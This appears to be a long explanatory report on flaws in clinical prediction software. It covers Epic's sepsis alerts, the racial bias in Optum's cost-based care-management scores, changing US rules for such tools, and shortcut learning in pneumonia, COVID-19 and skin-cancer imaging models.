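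Hospitals can reduce the burden by muting further alerts for a patient after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alarm could mute later alerts just as the patient was becoming ill. Hospitals should therefore check how many correct warnings they would lose before muting alerts.

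None of the three studies measured whether the new model saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not design theirs to do so, and the other two teams hid the scores from staff. The natural next step would be a trial like MetroHealth's that uses the new model and enrolls enough patients to detect a difference in deaths.

### What hospitals did

Some hospitals acted without waiting for a new model. STAT reported in 2026 that the original had sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. CT Lin, chief medical information officer of one health system, estimated that there were about 30 false alarms for each correct one. His system sent the alerts to a dedicated monitoring team, which decided when to contact bedside staff, according to a STAT article quoted by Bjarnason in *AI in healthcare*. This kept most false alarms away from busy nurses, but it required a hospital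 to pay people to monitor the alerts.

All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study kept using the original model for alerts until they switched to the new one. Michigan's data begin in November 2024, immediately after its switch, so the hospital where researchers had exposed the flaw was apparently still using the original model more than three years later. It may have improved how staff handled the alerts in the meantime, and it would have had to weigh a weak warning against having none.

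Upgrading also takes work. Before Mass General Brigham could test the new model, its staff had to match each input to the hospital's own records and train the model on about 250,000 past encounters. A small hospital may not have enough staff or patients to do this. It could use the standard version, as Tuttle and colleagues did, but would still need to choose a threshold. To catch 60% of cases, the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37, so copying another hospital's threshold could produce far too many alerts or far too few.

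In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organisations on the original model and 78 on the new one. By August, 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the original. Hospitals can also now buy from competitors, including Bayesian Health, whose sepsis software received federal clearance as a medical device in 2026.

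## The health-care algorithm that used cost as a measure of need

American hospitals and insurers use software to decide which patients should get extra help with serious long-term illnesses. In 2019, researchers reported that one of the most widely used products, Optum's Impact Pro, gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. It based the scores on how much it predicted each patient's care would cost, and less money was spent on Black patients. Optum confirmed the result on its own data and worked with the researchers on a trial version that reduced the bias by 84%. There is no public evidence that customers received that version, and nobody appears to have published a retest.

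### How the software selected patients

Care management programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment to patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals try to reserve places for the patients who will benefit most. Impact Pro gives each patient a risk score based on details such as age and sex, but not race, and on the previous year's insurance claims, which include diagnoses, medicines and costs.

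*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, who decided whether they would benefit. Everyone else "just got screened out", Ziad Obermeyer said in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* (2023).

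The researchers had the software's inputs and scores, knew what it was designed to predict, and could check the patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely get this much access to a commercial product, and it let the researchers find the cause of the disparity as well as measure it.

### The gap at the cut-off

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

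To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

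Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so they were already overrepresented among those selected. A hospital that checked only their share of those selected might have concluded that the software favoured them. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the health of patients with the same score.

### Why predicting cost produced the bias

A prediction model learns from past records to predict a quantity, known as its label. No medical record contains a figure for "need for extra care", so developers must choose a substitute. Optum chose total medical spending over the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more, insurers keep detailed records of spending, and the programmes are partly meant to save money.

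The software's scores were well calibrated for cost among both Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average spending the next year was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, annual spending was $1,801 lower on average for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, difficulty getting time off work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A patient who gets less care for any of these reasons has lower bills. The software learned to predict lower bills for similar patients and gave them lower scores, so places went to healthier people who had already been getting more care.

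The kind of care differed too. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Care management is supposed to prevent such emergencies.

Microsoft reduced the bias in its gender classifier by making it more accurate, but greater accuracy would not have solved the problem here. A model that predicted spending perfectly would still have given lower scores to people who got less care. Optum had already left race out of the inputs, and that did not prevent the bias.

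### Changing what the model predicts

The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
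| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for less of the hospital's spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find its most expensive patients would have had a reason to prefer predicting cost.

Even the best of these models fell well short of the simulation's 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, whereas a model has to predict them from the previous year's records, so a customer should not expect a repaired product to reach 46.5%.

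After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted Optum, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction.

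This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because the rest of the model stayed the same. It also shows that Optum could repair the model using diagnoses already in its insurance records, whereas IBM had to look for more varied photographs to improve its gender classifier.

The trial provides much less evidence about the product that hospitals were using, because it tested an experimental model on existing records. The researchers described this as a first step and hoped to include the improvements in "a future round of algorithm development". The trial also measured success by chronic conditions, which were close to what the new label measured. A harder test would have used blood pressure or kidney function, preferably at hospitals that had not supplied the data. The trial covered only people with commercial insurance, so the result might have been different for people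 on Medicare or Medicaid.

Later research supports changing the label but suggests that this may not be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same kinds of label using a different measure of bias. When the label was chronic conditions, the racial difference disappeared among high-risk patients but remained among patients at lower risk. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected in the Optum case. Past spending, for example, might make a model better at predicting cost because it reflects how easily a patient can get care.

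### Optum's response

Although Optum worked with the researchers, it was defensive in public. The company thanked them but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a 2019 news story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It said hospitals should consider many things besides the cost model, most importantly the doctor's expertise. In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, it also said the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost".

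The researchers objected to hospitals using predicted cost to decide who needed help. Optum was right that its cost predictions were accurate, but the researchers had not disputed that.

The point about doctors is more relevant, since most referrals went through them. But doctors at the hospital corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each score band would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors also could not correct scores below the 55th percentile, because the hospital did not refer those patients to them.

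Obermeyer describes the company more favourably than its public statements do. He told the Commonwealth Fund that the people he dealt with were "genuinely motivated to fix it". He worked with them without pay, and none of the researchers received money from the company. That makes his account more credible, but their intentions in 2019 are not evidence that Optum later changed the product.

### The state inquiries

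New York acted almost immediately. On 25 October 2019, the state's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to the head of UnitedHealth Group, which owns Optum. They told the company to show that the Impact Pro algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. The letter began an investigation, and the officials wrote that state law barred insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*.

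The demand was unusually direct, and UnitedHealth was well placed to respond because it runs a large insurer and sells the software. But New York does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it isn't clear whether the company proved its case, changed the model or did neither.

That December, US senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). Among other things, they asked the insurers whether they routinely audited their algorithms for bias, and they wanted answers by the end of the month (Fierce Healthcare, *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*). The letters could not force the companies to change their software.

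In August 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked 30 hospital chief executives to list the commercial software their hospitals used for clinical decisions, operating-room schedules and billing. He offered them confidentiality in return, according to KFF Health News' *After Election Win, California’s AG Turns to Investigating Hospital Algorithms* (2022). His office already believed that biased tools were probably contributing to unequal care, the law firm Jones Day reported in *California Attorney General Initiates Novel Investigation Into Potential Health Care Algorithm Bias* (2022).

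Even a list of the algorithms in use would have been useful. Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that most of the organisations he had worked with did not have one, and that nobody was in charge of checking their algorithms. But the promise of confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether any hospital changed its practice. In March 2026, Bonta's office issued *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* (2026) to oppose the removal of a federal transparency rule for health software. The statement still cited the 2019 study as an example of bias, but gave no results from the inquiry.

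### Whether the software still predicts cost

Optum has continued to sell Impact Pro. Its undated product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, carries a notice about the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, so it dates from 2024 or later. On that page, Optum still promotes the software as a way to find the people "who will benefit most" from these programmes and lists forecasts of cost among its features. It also mentions forecasts of medical needs, but does not explain what the score used to select patients is trained to predict. The company may have adopted a better label without advertising it. UnitedHealth Group says it is committed to checking its AI for bias, but that general commitment does not show whether the label has changed.

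A hospital that uses the current version could re-test it fairly easily by comparing the chronic conditions and test results of patients of different races who have the same score, as the original researchers did. Such studies are rare, however. A federal evidence review, AHRQ's *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, found only 17 that examined how health-care algorithms affect racial and ethnic disparities.

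A year after the study came out, Ross (2020), in *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care*, reported that at least half a dozen common products besides Optum's predicted cost in a similar way. None of the developers of the most widely used systems warned customers about racial disparities. One algorithm scored a white patient four times as high as a Black patient with very similar health problems. Obermeyer later helped several insurers check their software, and every tool that predicted cost was biased. He expected the same repair to work on these tools, but did not name the insurers or give figures.

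At least one competitor checked its products after the study. Milliman (2020), a consulting firm that sells risk scores, tested two of its models designed for Medicare patients and found no indication of racial bias. The firm ran the test itself and used insurance claims, which don't include the blood pressure readings and laboratory results that had helped confirm the bias in Impact Pro.

Other developers kept trying to predict spending more accurately. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* (2022) recommends adding data on patients' social circumstances to find those with high future spending. This could make the bias worse when the model is trained to predict cost. Given data showing that a patient has no transport, the model might correctly predict fewer appointments and lower bills, and so give a lower score to someone who needs more help.

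California's Medicaid programme, which covers nearly 15 million people, has taken a different approach. In its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document Summary* (2025), the California Department of Health Care Services criticises existing tools for their "narrow focus on cost or utilization". Its own algorithm predicts events such as hospital admissions and deaths, as well as who will go without care they probably need, so rarely seeing a doctor can raise a patient's score. Health plans will have to assess everyone the algorithm rates as high-risk, starting no earlier than July 2026.

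The department doesn't cite the 2019 study in its summary, so any influence is plausible but undocumented. It does check for the kind of disparity the study found, and aims to keep sensitivity for each racial group to at least 80% of the state average. That average is about 23% or 24%, so the algorithm could meet the target while finding just 19% of the patients in one group who go on to have serious problems. The algorithm still learns from insurance claims, so it is likely to miss illnesses that no doctor has recorded.

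## American rules for clinical prediction software

Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of American hospitals without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medical devices. Since 2022, the federal government has adopted three policies that could expose or prevent flaws like those in the Epic and Optum products. The FDA said that sepsis alerts count as medical devices. The health department required vendors of medical-record software to disclose how they had built and tested their predictive tools, and it told hospitals not to discriminate through the tools they use. The disclosure requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The other two remain, but neither appears to have led to a public penalty over a prediction tool.

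### The exemption for decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out:

1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
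3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A vendor can decide for itself that its product qualifies, without asking the FDA.

The exemption relies on the doctor to catch the software's errors. This works well for a program that suggests a dose from a published guideline, because the doctor can check the guideline, but it works badly for a sepsis alert. A nurse who saw a score of 7 from Epic's original model had no practical way to tell whether the formula had weighted its inputs sensibly.

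Staff who carefully reviewed every alert would still not have found the cases the model missed, because those cases produced no alert. Finding them requires a test across many patients, like the one at Michigan.

### The FDA's guidance on sepsis alerts

The FDA published its interpretation of the exemption on 28 September 2022. The FDA treated software that warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device. The factors it considered included how urgent the decision was and how far the software automated it, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking, which is especially likely when someone has only minutes to act.

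The FDA issued the guidance 15 months after the Michigan study but had already published drafts in 2017 and 2019, so the study can't have started the process. It may have made sepsis a more obvious example.

Device law can require a vendor to deal with a flaw. The vendor needs evidence that the product works for its stated purpose before selling it, and must report serious injuries and malfunctions afterwards. FDA guidance has less force. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* says that such guidance creates no legally enforceable duties and that the FDA can change it at any time. A vendor that disagrees with the FDA's reading and keeps selling faces no consequences until the agency brings a case under device law.

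In April 2024, Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, became the first AI tool for sepsis to get through FDA review. It combines blood tests with vital signs and other patient data to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The FDA authorised it for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Its role is narrower than that of Epic's model because it can't find patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis.

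Bayesian Health's clearance in 2026 shows that a vendor of continuous sepsis monitoring can also be cleared, but Epic does not appear to have announced a clearance for either version of its model. Hospitals were still using both versions nearly three years after the guidance, and the FDA does not seem to have challenged this publicly. The agency may have been reluctant to make hospitals switch off a warning system they had built into their routines.

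Device review is also arguably a poor fit for this software. When hospitals train Epic's revised model on their own patients, each ends up with a slightly different model, so reviewing one version provides little information about the others. But this variation is also a reason to test each version, and the exemption leaves that testing to hospitals.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

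The revised FDA guidance makes it easier for software that offers a single recommendation to stay exempt from device regulation, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. It also drops the discussion of automation bias and urgency from the part on what counts as supporting a professional. JD Supra concludes that vendors now have more ways to avoid regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift because many earlier policies remain.

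For sepsis, Covington's reading seems better. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation and ethics, still lists time-critical alarms for stroke and sepsis among the FDA's examples of devices, so the official status of Epic's alert has probably not changed.

### The duty to disclose

The health department instead acted through the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. Vendors don't have to seek certification, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so a condition of certification affects almost every hospital in the country.

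ONC proposed the disclosure rule, HTI-1, in April 2023 and finalized it in January 2024. It covered tools that learn relationships from training or example data and use them to produce an output, such as a risk score. From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 pieces of information about each such tool they supplied with their certified software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these items, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the vendor would monitor it. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks.

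Sepsis was central to ONC's economic case. The office estimated that hospitals with better information would choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. This reasoning is so similar to the Michigan finding that the finding probably had some influence. California's attorney general also cited the Optum study to defend HTI-1, the transparency rule.

HTI-1 did not set a minimum accuracy or require a vendor to correct a model that performed badly. A label also depends on the vendor's own figures, so a federal label could have repeated the figures from Epic's fact sheet, which were inaccurate at Michigan.

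The other details on the label might have helped more. A hospital could have asked whether Epic's model recognised sepsis early enough to be useful if it knew that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. Learning that a care management score predicted spending could have led a hospital to ask whether spending was a good measure of need. But the details could help only if someone at the hospital read the label, saw the problem and had the authority to act on it.

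### The repeal

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the duty took effect, ONC proposed to drop it. ONC wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the required information. It also had not found evidence that the rule led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local patients. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to expect hospitals to find the information valuable.

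This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a hospital committee that reads a label before buying a tool has no reason to announce it, and any record of who opened the page would be in the hospital's or vendor's own systems. ONC could have asked for those records. ONC based its claim that clinicians lack the time or training to use the labels on a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the vendors that had to produce the labels. The supporters of HTI-1 did not have much better evidence, since the $3 billion was a forecast and nobody appears to have measured whether hospitals chose better models.

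Politics also contributed to the repeal of the labels, so the repeal isn't evidence only of their failure. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order on safe AI and told agencies to review actions taken under it. ONC had proposed the labels more than six months before Biden's order, but acknowledged that many of its own aims matched the order's.

The vendors' complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss. HTI-1 covered predictive tools that came with certified record software but not similar products from other technology companies. The EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable". A hospital could have received a detailed label for Epic's sepsis model and no label for a competing model it bought separately. Extending the duty to all companies selling these tools would have solved that problem too, but ONC said it lacked the authority.

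Vendors also objected to the cost of supporting predictive tools that might use any item on a federal list of standard health data. The list includes telephone numbers, which few clinical models need. ONC proposed shortening the list, which alone would have cut some of that cost without removing the labels.

Nonalgorithmic reports that most people who commented on the labels opposed removing them. Some argued that the labels were meant for the teams that buy software and check its safety, more than for clinicians on a night shift. ONC accepted that transparency had value but kept its plan to remove the labels. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

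ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The labels were therefore still compulsory in early December. The rule also ends the requirement to manage the tools' risks. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

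The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of $108.1 million a year, continuing indefinitely, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The annual savings add up to about $1.1 billion over ten years before discounting, compared with the $3 billion that ONC had once expected from better sepsis models alone. The new estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so the labels account for only part of the savings.

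Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write all 31 items into their contracts and require new answers whenever a vendor updates a model. A large health system may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small hospital that depends on its vendor for nearly everything may not.

A Medicare pilot shows that a determined customer can find problems with its AI vendors. Six vendors supply AI that helps decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of them in the first three months. Its concerns included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, which raised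 the overall approval rate to 84%.

The agency could do this because it had hired the vendors and kept records of their performance. But it did not announce the demands, so doctors and patients in the pilot had no way to know about them at the time.

### The rule against discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the health department added a provision on "patient care decision support tools", which include both sepsis alerts and scores used to pick patients for extra care. According to the American College of Radiology, hospitals and other covered organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply.

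Unlike the disclosure rule, the provision requires deployers to act. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that using them leads to discrimination. It could change a threshold, add a human check or stop using the tool. The provision doesn't require the vendor to repair its model, and it doesn't cover a model that misses sepsis equally often in every group.

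The focus on inputs fits the best-known case of bias poorly. Optum's software did not use race, and its bias came from predicting cost. A hospital would still have had to include the software in the search because it used age and sex. But staff who checked only whether it used race would have found nothing wrong. To find the bias, they would have had to compare the health of patients with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

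Hospitals can fairly object that they must answer for models they did not build and often can't inspect. The disclosure rule would have eased that problem, and the health department had worked to align it with the rule against discrimination. ONC's repeal of the disclosure rule increases reliance on the rule against discrimination and takes away information that hospitals could use to comply with it.

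Enforcement has been uncertain from the start. As the compliance date approached, the American College of Radiology warned that the intentions of the health department, HHS, had become less clear after a reorganisation and the removal of several online compliance guides. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity. HHS (2026) said the following June that the rule's core protections remained in effect. The department does not appear to have announced any action against a hospital over a decision support tool.

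## Shortcuts in medical imaging software

A model that reads medical images can get the right answers by relying on a shortcut, a signal that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. For example, if most of the sick patients in the data come from one hospital, the model can do well by recognising that hospital's X-ray machines. Researchers have found shortcuts in experimental models for pneumonia and COVID-19, and in a skin-cancer program on sale in Europe. In a 2019 test, that program wrongly flagged more than half of a set of harmless moles when there was surgical ink on the skin. The manual now tells doctors not to use the program's score near markings, but nobody appears to have published a re-test with ink.

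### How a model learns to recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained models to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

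One model was trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data. At a threshold that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia from NIH and Mount Sinai, and 77% of those from Indiana.

The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two original hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-rays, would have achieved an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the model on each hospital's patients separately, so that recognising the hospital no longer helped, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

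To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall pneumonia rate, but the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
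| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the rates became more unequal, the model seemed to do better at the hospitals whose X-rays it was trained on, but it did worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.09. Even so, the gap between the last two columns was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one.

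A separate model could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify it. The scanner, the processing software and the hospital's file compression may all leave traces that people don't notice.

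Using data from only one hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. At Mount Sinai, a model could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked at the images.

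### COVID-19 models

The COVID-19 pandemic made shortcuts very likely. Researchers wanted models quickly and had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so many took those images from one source and images of healthy people from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then perfectly predicted the disease in these datasets.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind. The COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly copied from figures in scientific papers, and the others came from NIH. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler models, which might have been less able to learn such details, did no better.

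To find the cause, the researchers mapped the image areas that most affected the models' answers. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the picture. Such maps can be hard to interpret, so the team also edited the X-rays. Replacing a marker with one typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect, which is good evidence that the models were using the markers.

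DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing a model at another hospital, the usual safeguard, can miss a shortcut. Their models could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a model that identifies bedside X-rays will pass the test without detecting disease. Epic's original sepsis model had a similar weakness because it relied on antibiotic orders.

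A larger review suggests that these problems were common. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) searched for studies of new models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. The search found 2,212 studies, and the final version of the review included 62. None of their models was fit for clinical use, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*. The reviewers had screened out weaker papers, so the excluded studies were probably no better. One flaw was that a model could do well just by telling children from adults, because children were much less likely to have COVID-19.

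Most of these were research models, so they had no vendor to repair them or customers to complain. Other researchers could not easily repair them either, because only one in five models came with shared code, according to VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis*. The useful response to such a finding is to keep the model out of hospitals and build the next one from better data.

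### Whether developers can remove a shortcut

The balanced training set in Zech and colleagues' experiment is one possible repair. Compared with the most unbalanced set, it raised the AUC in Indiana from 0.641 to 0.732 but lowered it at the original two hospitals from 0.899 to 0.739. A vendor that made this repair would have a product that worked better for new customers but scored worse on the vendor's own test data. Without data from elsewhere, the vendor might conclude that the repair had failed.

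Balancing works only for differences that developers know about and can measure. Another method, adversarial training, penalises a model for learning features that reveal irrelevant information, such as which hospital an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that methods that hide the source can't help when every sick patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another. With such data, a model that couldn't distinguish the sources couldn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones either.

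*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that less biased and more accurately labelled data can help, but adding more images may not. The paper's free software checks large collections of X-rays and picks out images for a person to review, so developers can find problems before they train a model.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* provides evidence that careful data collection can avoid shortcuts. It describes models that each detect one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, the models detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the COVID-19 images and the others. Three collections assembled by medical professionals did not have these differences.

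One of those three, from the Spanish region of Valencia, had also supplied COVID-19 images to DeGrave and colleagues. They found that models trained on it did badly elsewhere, even though their healthy images came from the same region. The two results are compatible because DeGrave's team took the healthy images from a separate collection, and because the detectors checked only for particular differences, whereas DeGrave's models could use any difference, including how patients were positioned. A clean result from a detector therefore rules out only the shortcuts it can recognise.

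Developers also have to work out whether a shortcut is the problem. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution. The second set covered almost another year of the pandemic, during which the patients, the virus and the treatments changed. A fall like that could come from a shortcut, those changes or the particular images in the training set.

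### Surgical ink and a skin-cancer program

Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial product made by the German company FotoFinder, has the same kind of flaw. A doctor photographs a mole through a magnifying lens, and the software scores the mole from 0 to 1 for its similarity to malignant lesions. A score of 0.5 or more means the doctor should look at the mole very carefully.

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affected software already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. The table converts their percentages into numbers of moles.

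| Photographs | Harmless moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | Melanomas caught, of 23 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 | 22 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 58 | 23 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 3 | 23 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. The researchers suggest this happened because melanomas had ink more often than harmless moles did in the software's training photographs. The comparison is unusually convincing because it used the same moles with and without ink. Ink did not hide any melanomas, which would have been more dangerous, but a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary operation.

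False alarms rose much more than the AUC fell, so the ink mostly raised the scores without changing their order. A higher threshold would therefore have suited the marked photographs but risked missing melanomas in the unmarked ones.

Cropping worked better than leaving out the ink. The surrounding skin may have contained other features that caused errors, or the software may do better when the mole fills more of the picture. The result suggested changing the product to crop every photograph automatically. The researchers instead advised doctors to avoid markings in photographs meant for the software.

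### What the maker and later studies did

A second study, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021), found a similar flaw. Many skin cameras add a scale bar to the picture so that doctors can judge a mole's size. The researchers digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to photographs of 130 moles and melanomas. Without a scale bar, the software correctly identified 87.9% of the harmless moles. With four of the six designs, that fell to between 0% and 43.9%.

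The worst design made the software flag every harmless mole while still missing at least one melanoma. With one design the AUC fell to 0.520, close to guessing, so no choice of threshold could have made the software accurate. A clinic's results could therefore depend heavily on which company made its camera.

By then the software had learned from more than 150,000 images, up from about 120,000 reported in the ink study. FotoFinder had evidently continued to develop the product, but the additional images had not stopped irrelevant marks from affecting its results. Running the newer version on the original inked photographs would have been a simple way to re-test the 2019 finding, but no such result appears to have been published.

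FotoFinder (2024) tells doctors in its user manual not to use the score within 30 mm of "contaminations or markings (e.g. tattoos)". This rule would cover surgical ink and may be a response to the 2019 study. But the manual gives no reason for the rule, and it may have been in an edition published before the study. Comparing the 2018 and 2020 manuals could settle this.

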